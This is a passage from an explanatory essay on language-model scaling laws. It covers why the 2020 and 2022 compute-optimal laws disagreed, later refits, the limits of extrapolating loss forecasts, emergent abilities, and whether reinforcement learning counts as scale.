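Gopher's extra 210 billion parameters lower the middle term by 0.03, but its shorter training raises the last term by 0.09. The formula can also be used to find the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. Adding 1 percent to the parameters lowers the middle term by about 0.34 percent, and adding 1 percent to the tokens lowers the last term by about 0.28 percent. Each addition takes the same amount of extra compute, so the split is best when both reduce the loss by the same amount. For Gopher, an extra percent of text would have lowered the loss four times as much as an extra percent of parameters.

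Chinchilla was clearly a better model than Gopher, although their losses differed by only 0.05. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of 62 tasks, it averaged 65.1 percent against Gopher's 54.4. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the common-sense tests they shared, with less than a seventh of the parameters and about two thirds of the training compute.

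The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla's training used a newer version of the procedure that adjusts the parameters and stored those parameters more precisely. Hoffmann and colleagues found that these changes alone improved smaller models. Chinchilla also had four times as much training text, which made overlap with the tests more likely. The cost of training limited the researchers to two runs at this scale. They ran a better-controlled comparison at a smaller scale, training a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a 4.7-billion-parameter model with 10²¹ operations each. These were roughly the sizes that the 2022 and 2020 laws recommended, respectively, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

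Under the new law, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, should have been trained on around 4 trillion tokens, more than twelve times what OpenAI gave it. With the compute OpenAI used and Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the best model would have had about 51 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed "the race to train larger and larger models" for results well below what the same compute could have produced.

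### Why the two laws disagreed

The two groups disagreed widely even though both had carefully measured the same kind of network. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a reasonable explanation, but it turned out to account for little of the disagreement. They suspected the cause was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and which researchers usually lower towards the end of training. The 2020 experiments used one long schedule for every run, so a model judged partway through was still taking large steps and looked worse than it would have with a schedule matched to its shorter run.

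A bigger cause was how the two groups counted parameters. A language model contains a table, called the embedding, that turns each token in its vocabulary into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out because their curves looked cleaner without it. In a large model that hardly matters, but in a small one the table can be most of the model. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song estimated the relationship from the models in the DeepMind study:

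total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the count without the table. With N at 1 million, the total is about 5.7 million. With N at 1 billion, it is about 1.05 billion. The 2020 count therefore goes up a thousandfold between these two models, while the real size goes up only about 180-fold. Anyone using that count will think that the best model size rises much faster with compute than it does.

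To test whether this was enough to explain the gap, Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to simulate training runs in the 2020 range of sizes and counted parameters the 2020 way. They got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted the table's parameters and 0.74 when they didn't.

Porian and colleagues took the more expensive route of reproducing the 2020 result and then correcting one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. Their starting point was higher than 0.73 because the 2020 researchers had measured 0.88 and brought it down with a later adjustment for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. On one of their two collections of web text, the exponent fell as follows:

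| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 experiments | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| Learning rate lowered to suit each run | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each size, constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute of the smallest models by about 90 percent. In 2020, the warm-up, during which the learning rate gradually rises, lasted for about the first 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size. For many small models, that was longer than the best total training time. These small models also processed so much text between updates that they got only a few hundred updates in all. DeepMind's explanation was that the fall in the learning rate had not been matched to each run,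 but matching it moved the exponent by only 0.03.

All of these problems were worst in the smallest experiments, where they made the best model for a given budget look smaller than it was. In one reproduction, the apparent best model had up to 2,600 training tokens per parameter. A line fitted through those points rises too steeply, so extending it to a large budget gives a model that is too large. These problems can explain the mistake without any preference for size. The 2020 researchers disclosed the choices involved and had tried to correct for one of them. But the error happened to favour what OpenAI's leaders already wanted to build, and it stood for two years until a rival laboratory tested it at scale.

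Pearce and Song also explained why the 2020 compute law and the DeepMind formula give different estimates of the effect of extra compute on the loss. The 2020 law has no floor, so ten times the compute always lowers the loss by 11 percent. In the DeepMind formula, only the part of the loss above the floor shrinks. With the corrected constants described below, ten times the compute removes about a third of that part. For a model like Chinchilla, whose loss is already close to the floor, that lowers the total loss by less than 3 percent. An investor could correctly describe the same increase in compute as a reduction of one third or of 3 percent.

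### Errors in the 2022 formula, and newer fits

DeepMind's formula had mistakes of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. When they fitted the formula again, the constants came out differently:

loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

One of DeepMind's lead researchers confirmed that the original program had stopped searching for the best constants too early. Rounding an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the printed paper made the fit even worse. The original formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with the other two methods and with the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The corrected formula gives about 20. Under this formula, Chinchilla is almost exactly balanced by the test of equal gains, since one percent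 more text lowers its loss by nearly as much as one percent more parameters.

The correction also weakens the case against size. With the new constants, the predicted loss is 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap half as big as before. The printed constants implied that a model of unlimited size trained on 300 billion tokens would do no better than Chinchilla. With the corrected ones, a model of about 2 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla on that much text, but it would take between six and seven times as much compute to train.

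Besiroglu and colleagues also objected that DeepMind had stated the formula's exponent for model size too precisely. Establishing a range as narrow as DeepMind's, 0.454 to 0.455, would have taken some 600,000 experiments. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), a paper on extracting data from charts, repeated the check and again found an exponent of about 0.50, with an uncertainty more than forty times as wide as DeepMind's. This uncertainty is tolerable in practice. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, it leaves the best model size uncertain by a factor of about 1.4, much less than the fivefold gap between the 2020 and 2022 laws.

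More recent work supports growing parameters and text together but casts doubt on the formula. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted the recovered DeepMind data with a small neural network, which assumes no particular formula. Its average squared error on data held back from the fit was almost half that of the formula. The exponents were 0.48 for parameters and 0.50 for tokens, so the finding of equal growth doesn't depend on the formula. They also reproduced the old disagreement using networks of only two layers. The exponent for model size was 0.74 when they left out the embedding table, and growth was nearly equal when they included it.

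One result from Barkeshli and colleagues would shift the best split of compute further from parameters towards training text. With a different method of setting a network's starting values and learning rates, called maximal update parameterisation, the best number of parameters grew with compute to the power of about 0.42, and the best number of tokens to the power of about 0.58. Ten times the compute would then call for 2.6 times the parameters and 3.8 times the text. Barkeshli and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from networks of two and four layers that saw only 50 tokens at a time.

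Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found a more specific fault. DeepMind's formula adds the penalties for limited size and limited text as if they had nothing to do with each other. In two large sets of training runs, raising both together lowered the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. The formula was accurate for balanced models but was off by several percent for very large models with little text and for small models with a great deal. Videau and colleagues repaired it with one more constant, k:

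loss = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is the same as DeepMind's formula. Other values link the two penalties, as the 2020 equation for parameters and text did. The change reduced the typical error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. It also matters for planning, because the gap between the old and new formulas' best number of tokens per parameter widens as budgets grow, reaching a hundredfold at the largest budgets.

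The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is therefore less reliable than its fame suggests. It can also change with text quality. Besiroglu and colleagues mention work by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which models trained on cleaner text needed fewer tokens per parameter. But none of the later studies has returned to the 2020 advice to put nearly three quarters of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) into parameters.

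### Why the curves are power laws

In 2020 nobody could explain why the loss followed such simple curves. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws. Researchers now have partial explanations, mostly for how the amount of training text affects the loss.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that words far apart in a text still influence each other, but weakly. A model can use a weak connection only if it has enough text to tell it from chance. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of training tokens, while connections weaken as a power of distance, with an exponent they call β. More text therefore lets the model look further back. If β were 1, for example, four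 times the text would double the useful distance. Looking further back makes the next token easier to predict, again with diminishing returns, governed by a second exponent, γ. Together these give a loss that falls towards its floor as

D^(−γ/2β)

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β in a set of simple children's stories and in Wikipedia articles, and used them to predict the slope of the learning curve without fitting it. They then trained models on these texts, and the slopes were close to the prediction.

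Others trace the curves to different causes. Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, derive the slope from how repetitive the data is. They use the mathematics of a simpler learning method and extend it to transformers under added assumptions. Barkeshli and colleagues complicate both accounts. They trained small transformers on random walks through a random network of about 8,000 points. This data contained no power laws, yet the loss still followed power laws in both the number of parameters and the amount of data. Power laws in language may therefore affect the slope without being needed for the curve to exist.

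The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues covers models limited by the amount of training text, not by the number of parameters. It doesn't explain why adding parameters lowers the loss at the measured rate, so a founder's case for bigger models still rests on the fitted curves.

### More compute without a bigger model

People had used "scale" to mean both training compute and parameter count, and the 2022 result separated the two. Under both laws, more training compute lowers the loss if it is divided sensibly between parameters and text, so both supported betting on compute. But anyone who took "bigger is better" to mean more parameters had been wasting money. After March 2022, the evidence no longer supported a founder's preference for raising the parameter count without adding text.

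The same test can't be applied to the years before, because although GPT-3 and Gopher had too many parameters, the best published measurements recommended something like them. The evidence that Gopher, DeepMind's largest model, was too big came from DeepMind's own researchers. Gwern had described DeepMind as holding only the weaker version of the scaling hypothesis, but its researchers didn't conclude that scaling had failed. By their estimate, a model with a trillion parameters would be the best choice only if it were trained with about 10²⁶ operations, over 200 times as many as Gopher, and it would need more than 20 trillion tokens.

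Companies changed course quickly. Pearce and Song credit the Chinchilla paper with starting a trend towards smaller models trained on more text. Google's PaLM 2, announced in May 2023, was smaller than the first PaLM but used more training compute. *EfficientLLM* (2025), a survey of ways to make language models more efficient, gives the lesson as a rule of thumb, "scale model size and data in tandem".

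Many developers went well past 20 tokens per parameter, because the laws minimise only training compute. A company also pays each time someone uses the model, and that cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Under the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half the size of Chinchilla, could reach the same loss with about 3.6 trillion tokens. It would take 30 percent more compute to train, but half as much for each token it read or produced in use. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have saved as much compute as the extra training required. A popular service can reach that total, but a research model with few users may never reach it.

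Meta's Llama models show how far this went. The first generation, from February 2023, included a model with about 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model from April 2024 was trained on about 15 trillion, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Its training took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, more than that of Gopher, which had 35 times as many parameters. This ratio of tokens to parameters is far above the optimum under either law when only training compute counts, and it falls in the range where Videau and colleagues found DeepMind's formula unreliable. It makes sense only for a developer that expects heavy use or wants a model that runs on modest hardware.

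The largest models also grew, but the amount of text used to train them grew more. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. It used about 120 times the training compute of GPT-3 and 52 times the text, but had only 2.3 times the parameters. If Meta had scaled up from GPT-3 using the 2020 exponents, the same compute would have trained a model with nearly 6 trillion parameters.

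## How far the laws can be extrapolated, and what loss says about ability

DeepMind fitted its formula to models with up to 16 billion parameters, and Meta later trained a Llama model with 405 billion. A company planning a run so far beyond earlier measurements has to assume that the curve continues and that a lower loss will make the model more useful. These are the second and third premises of the argument for building bigger.

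Estimating a value between measured points is interpolation, and estimating one beyond them is extrapolation. Kaplan and colleagues measured models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their law to a model with 100 million is interpolation, while applying it to GPT-3's 175 billion is extrapolation. Extrapolation is riskier because formulas that agree within the measured range can separate outside it. Take two invented laws, where k counts tenfold increases in compute:

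law A: loss = 3.00 × 0.891^k

law B: loss = 1.00 + 2.00 × 0.83^k

Law A has no floor on loss, and law B has a floor of 1.00. Over the first hundredfold increase, their predictions differ by at most about half a percent, which ordinary noise could hide. After a millionfold increase, law A predicts a loss of 1.50 and law B predicts 1.65. That difference is at least three times the difference DeepMind's formula gives between Gopher and Chinchilla.

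### Forecasts made before the result

A curve fitted after the results are known is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers can leave out a run that doesn't fit or pick a formula that matches the results, often without noticing. If the fit is bad, they may never publish it. Writing down a forecast before the large run finishes keeps them from adjusting it to the results, and publishing it in advance also keeps them from hiding it if it turns out to be wrong.

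The best-known early forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and it was very accurate.

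OpenAI needed this accuracy because a run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings. Its engineers had spent much of the project developing training methods that behave the same way at every scale, so the result reflects well on their engineering as well as on the law. The result is weaker as public evidence because the report doesn't give GPT-4's size or training compute. Outsiders also saw the forecast only alongside the outcome, so OpenAI could have chosen not to publish a forecast that missed.

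A 2026 result is much easier to check because it comes from Marin, a project that releases its models, data and code. *About Delphi* describes a family of Marin models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Marin fitted a law to the smaller models and registered a forecast for the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and trained on about 630 billion tokens. The final loss came within 0.2 percent of the forecast, although the run used 300 times as much compute as Marin had used to make the forecast.

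The 0.2 percent error looks slightly smaller than it should, because it is measured against the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. DeepMind's corrected formula would give a model like this a loss of about 2.04, of which scale can affect only 0.22. An error of 0.2 percent is about 0.004, or 2 percent of that smaller part, which is still very good.

Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported a second test. The model had 129 billion parameters but used only 16 billion for any one token. Marin had registered a predicted loss of 2.252. The final loss was lower, so the forecast was too pessimistic.

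Both Marin runs used about a third of GPT-3's training compute, and the largest Llama 3.1 model used nearly 400 times as much as either Marin run. So the forecasts that outsiders can check most fully are for models far smaller than the ones companies sell. OpenAI's forecast was for one of the leading models of its day, but outsiders can check less of it.

### When extrapolation fails

Marin's 25-billion-parameter model was trained on about 25 tokens per parameter, close to the best ratio for its compute. Many companies train smaller models on far more text. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) explain why a scaling law that works at one ratio may fail at another in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*.

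Suppose a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter ends with a loss 0.60 above the floor. Limited size and limited text might each add 0.30, or size might add 0.50 and text 0.10. If both penalties shrink at the same rate, these two splits imply the same loss for every larger model trained at the same ratio, so more runs at 20 tokens per parameter can't show which is right. Training the original model on fifty times as much text would distinguish them. With an exponent of 0.35, the text penalty would fall to about a quarter of its former value, leaving the loss 0.38 above the floor under the first split and 0.53 under the second.

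The two exponents in the corrected DeepMind formula are 0.348 and 0.366, close enough to make this a practical problem. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 million to 77 million parameters. In 97.3 percent of comparisons, laws fitted to runs that varied size and text independently were better at predicting new models than laws fitted to runs at fixed ratios. The team also checked 24 published sets of experiments and found that 13 had too little variety in their ratios to pin down the two penalties well. Most of the 13 fell only mildly short, and DeepMind's set had enough variety. Because the newly trained models were tiny, this work doesn't show how large the errors would be for a commercial model.

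Poorly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, can also spoil a forecast. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations no law was visible, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. A rough law appeared at 64 and an accurate one at 256. Good settings are harder to find for small models than for large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

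If a laboratory tunes its small models badly, their measured losses will be too high, so the fitted line will fall too steeply and the forecast for the big model will be too optimistic. Lourie and colleagues found that even with good tuning, small errors grow as the line extends. They recommend relying on small experiments less for predicting an exact loss than for questions such as which of two designs gains more from scale.

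A curve can also change shape. Researchers have proposed "broken" scaling laws, which join stretches with different slopes. These can describe a bend already in the data, but measurements taken before a bend may give little information about where it will occur. Kaplan and colleagues expected their own predictions to break down in this general way before the point at which two of their laws contradict each other, and they warned that the location of that point was highly sensitive to the exact exponents.

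### The supply of text

Most published laws assume an unlimited supply of fresh text. If parameters and text grow in equal proportion, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. Scaling up the largest Llama 3.1 model this way would increase its training text from 15.6 trillion tokens to 156 trillion.

The corrected DeepMind formula gives an idea of what happens if Meta can't find more text. For 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives

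1.82 + 0.044 + 0.031 = 1.895

A model ten times the size, trained on the same text, would reduce the middle term to about 0.020. A model of unlimited size would reduce it to zero, but the 0.031 caused by limited text would remain. These figures are rough because they come from applying the formula far beyond the models DeepMind measured. The formula also implies that extra parameters always help, but a very large network trained on too little text can memorise it and get worse at predicting new text.

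Companies can train a model on the same text several times, but it usually learns less from a repeated page than from a new one. Scaling laws for repeated text, including one that Kricheli and colleagues analyse, therefore replace the number of tokens with an effective number. Companies can also buy private text or use models to generate more. Any of these may work well, but each changes the training data, so the old curve must be checked against new measurements before anyone can rely on it. A shortage of text makes extrapolation less certain, but it does not show that progress will stop.

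### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss does not determine what the model will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As training compute increases, the test score stays near chance and then rises steeply. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

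Another of their examples is Word in Context, a test in which the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example to follow, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the changes they had proposed, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. A believer in the scaling hypothesis would have made a better guess than GPT-3's creators, but only out of conviction, because the earlier scores showed no upward trend to extrapolate.

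Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how models were scored. They argued that all-or-nothing scores produce apparent jumps, while scores that measure gradual progress rise smoothly, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). *Agentic Large Language Models* reproduces a comparison from their work in which the jumps disappear when the measure changes.

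The arithmetic is simple. Imagine a question whose answer is ten tokens long and a marker who gives credit only if all ten are right. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of getting one token right, multiplied by itself ten times. Here are five invented models, each with half the loss of the one before on the tokens of the answer:

| Model | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
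|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The loss falls as regularly at the start as at the end. But on a test of 100 questions, the first model would probably score zero and the second about two, and anyone who saw only those two results would think such models couldn't do the task. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in real models in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*. The chance that a model ranked the correct token first rose smoothly with size, while the chance that it did so several times in a row followed a curve with a sharp rise.

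OpenAI used a related method to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It fitted a curve to the average logarithm of the pass rate, which improved smoothly, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecasts, recorded before training ended, were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and limited the method to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts. The forecasts therefore didn't cover cases in which a larger model might gain an ability that smaller ones lacked entirely.

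Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring method explained the sudden jumps. On six tasks with such jumps, they found that the loss improved even while the scores stayed flat. They still thought the explanation incomplete, because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer entirely right. They also couldn't predict from the improving loss when the scores would rise.

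Later work supports both objections. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues scored two sets of multiple-choice questions by the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Scores still improved only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when models unscramble words, a score that gives credit for near misses is only weakly related to the number of words they get exactly right. Predicting that score may therefore be of little use to someone who needs correct words.

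Some thresholds don't depend on how answers are scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers. This shows that real thresholds can exist, but not that they caused the jumps Wei and colleagues collected. Part of the remaining dispute is about what "emergent" means. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on one measure and rises steadily on another.

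Someone paying for a larger model mainly needs to know whether improvements that don't yet show in a test score can predict when the score will rise. The Delphi models give some encouraging evidence. Those trained with less than about 10²¹ operations score near chance on hard tests, but the probabilities they give to correct answers improve with scale. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the same models' results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. The largest model solved 25.9 percent. An ordinary curve fitted to the scores of models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² improved the forecast by only one point.

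They then made the test gradually easier. In one version, they showed each model a worked solution with some of the words hidden. With half the words hidden, even models trained with about 10¹⁹ operations solved more than 7 percent of the problems. Scores rose smoothly with both more help and more training compute, so the researchers could fit one formula to both and estimate the score without help. The most accurate version, in which a stronger model helped choose each token, predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points using only models trained with a thousandth of its compute or less.

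The researchers made these forecasts after the large models had already been scored, so the method still needs a test like Marin's. It also relies on hints from a worked solution or a stronger model, so it suits school mathematics better than abilities that no person or machine has yet shown.

### How many tasks follow a trend

Some scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public competition, collected examples. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a gamble was sensible given the odds, even if the outcome suggests otherwise. OpenAI's earlier models got worse at this task with scale, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating the earlier decline would have given the wrong prediction for GPT-4, just as extrapolating a flat trend did for Word in Context.

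Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how common such exceptions are, using 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. That study had reported predictable relationships between loss and performance. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to judge or showed no trend.

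The 39 percent figure is specific to the models and experiments behind it. None of the models had more than 6.9 billion parameters, and details of the experiment made a large difference. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second group's results because their models covered too narrow a range of losses. Better experiments might therefore make some of the irregular tasks predictable. But a founder who promises that the next model will have a particular skill needs evidence about that skill, since a falling average loss isn't enough.

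Average loss also leaves out useful information, since a model that improved a little on every token can have the same average as one that improved a lot on a few. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast a model's task scores from individual token probabilities and the model's earlier scores. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the average loss, had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss.

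On MMLU, the S-shaped curve had an error of 3.57 points, hardly better than the 3.87 from guessing the average score in the training data. Broken scaling laws had a larger error, 4.00. Across all the tasks, each method's average error was about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on repeat runs of familiar ones. The new network did well partly because its task was easier than predicting how a larger model would perform. It used the scores from the first fifth of a training run to forecast the rest. This can help a company decide whether to stop a run early, but it can't be used to predict the performance of a model that hasn't started training.

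Averages over many tasks are usually smoother than individual scores because fluctuations in the individual scores partly cancel out. But a smooth average can hide very different rates of progress. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compared models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and found that more compute improved overall performance but did not even out differences between subjects and groups.

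### Loss is a better guide than size

Even with these exceptions, parameter count is not a better guide to ability than loss. Chinchilla had a lower loss than the much larger Gopher and outperformed it. Lourie and colleagues cite several studies in which models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, tended to perform equally well at the same loss.

Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on a stronger version of this result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues. If models are trained on the same text and have equal loss, they have equal abilities, even if they differ in size, settings, architecture or tokenization. Knowing the number of parameters then adds nothing to what the loss shows about ability. A larger model with no improvement in loss should therefore disappoint an investor.

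The condition about training text matters. The 2025 study compared models trained on two collections of web pages. On a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the two groups did equally well at equal loss when the researchers measured loss on one of those collections. When they measured loss on computer code, one group seemed to do much better than the other at equal loss. On a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from web pages to code reversed which group did better at equal loss. A company can therefore use loss to compare its own models while its training text stays the same, but loss is a poor way to compare them with a rival's. Even when the training text stays the same, knowing that two models with equal loss will have equal abilities doesn't let the company predict which abilities models will have at a loss nobody has reached yet.

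Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that some tasks have a ceiling that no amount of scale can raise. A prompt may leave out something the answer depends on, such as a customer's preferences, and even a perfect model can't recover it. Adding the missing facts helps, but some uncertainty always remains where the right answer is a matter of taste. Majumdar found that scores on most writing tests had levelled off well below full marks, while the mathematics scores that had levelled off were nearly perfect. The ceiling applies to how much a model's output can reveal about one particular target answer. It doesn't limit how useful models can become, because a story can be excellent without resembling the one the examiner had in mind.

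### Altman's logarithm

In *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Part of this restates a measured law. In base-10 logarithms, the 2020 law for training compute becomes

−log(loss) = 0.050 × log(C) − 0.42

where C is in petaflop-days. If "intelligence" means the left-hand side, Altman's formula is the law that Kaplan and colleagues measured, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.05 units of intelligence. The slope is also well supported. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that fit a power law without a floor find an exponent of about 0.05.

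But Altman didn't define intelligence this way, and how encouraging the formula is depends on the definition. If intelligence means the fall in loss itself, a model that starts at 3.00 gains 0.33 from the first tenfold increase, 0.29 from the second and 0.26 from the third. Over a short range, these gains are close enough to equal to fit the word "roughly". They can't stay equal forever, because steps of 0.33 would take the loss to zero after a little more than nine tenfold increases, and text is never fully predictable.

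The gains shrink faster if the law includes a floor below which loss cannot fall. Under the corrected DeepMind formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.16 above the floor. The next three tenfold increases in compute would lower it by about 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and all further increases together by less than 0.05. OpenAI's successful forecast for GPT-4 also used a law with a floor. Defining intelligence as minus the logarithm of the loss's distance from the floor would restore Altman's straight line, but that would be choosing the measure to suit the formula.

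Test scores don't provide the missing unit either. In the work of van Adrichem and colleagues, scores follow an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar number of points along the steep middle of the curve, much as Altman's formula suggests, but very few near the bottom and top. Tasks also reach the steep part at different scales, so the same tenfold increase may greatly improve a model's arithmetic without improving its translation. An average over many tasks would give one smoother number, but that number would depend on the choice of tasks.

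The resources in Altman's formula include the compute a model uses while answering, which the 2020 and 2022 laws don't cover, so that part of the formula needs separate evidence. He is right that scaling laws have been accurate over many orders of magnitude, but he also wrote that one can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and keep getting predictable gains. The GPT-4 forecast extrapolated to 10,000 times the compute of the models it was based on, and Marin's extrapolated to 300 times. Those successes are a good reason to trust the curve for another step or two. Unlimited spending would go well beyond that range and would also require ever more text, which a company may not be able to buy at any price.

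## Whether reinforcement learning and better algorithms count as scale

Since 2024, AI companies have put growing amounts of compute into training after pretraining and into generating longer answers, and their leaders call this scaling too. The word may well fit, but the claim that scale drives progress can be tested only if some progress could happen without scale. As people count more sources of progress as "scale", fewer results can count against the claim.

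### Scaling after pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns from existing text, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts. The model is given a problem with a known answer and writes perhaps sixteen solutions. A program checks them, then shifts the parameters so that the tokens in the correct solutions become more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. A company can scale this up with more problems, more attempts, longer attempts or more rounds. Learning this way takes a lot of compute, because an attempt may run to thousands of tokens but a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, whereas in pretraining every token supplies a correction.

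Inference compute can grow without further training, because a model can reason for longer before answering, or answer a question several times and use the most common answer. If the attempts at a yes-or-no question are independent, a majority vote improves accuracy only when each attempt is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that is right 60 percent of the time reaches 65 percent with three attempts and 73 percent with nine. If it is right only 40 percent of the time, a vote among nine attempts lowers its accuracy to 27 percent.

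In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and published two graphs of its accuracy on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used while answering. On both graphs, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line, with compute on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had solved 12 percent of the 2024 problems, while o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each problem and 83 percent with a vote among 64 attempts. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders could not work out how much more compute another ten points would take.

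These graphs look like scaling laws, but the vertical axis is a score on a chosen exam, which can't exceed 100 percent. The line must eventually bend, and Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) built the bend into their formula in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes, and called the best one ScaleRL. The score follows an S-shaped curve:

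score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Here is an invented case with R₀ at 20 percent, A at 60 percent, and C_mid and B both equal to 1:

| Compute | S-shaped curve | Straight line through the first three scores |
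|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 56% | 56% |
| 100 | 60% | 73% |

Up to 10 units, nobody could tell the two apart. The next tenfold increase adds less than 4 points, instead of the 16 expected from the straight line.

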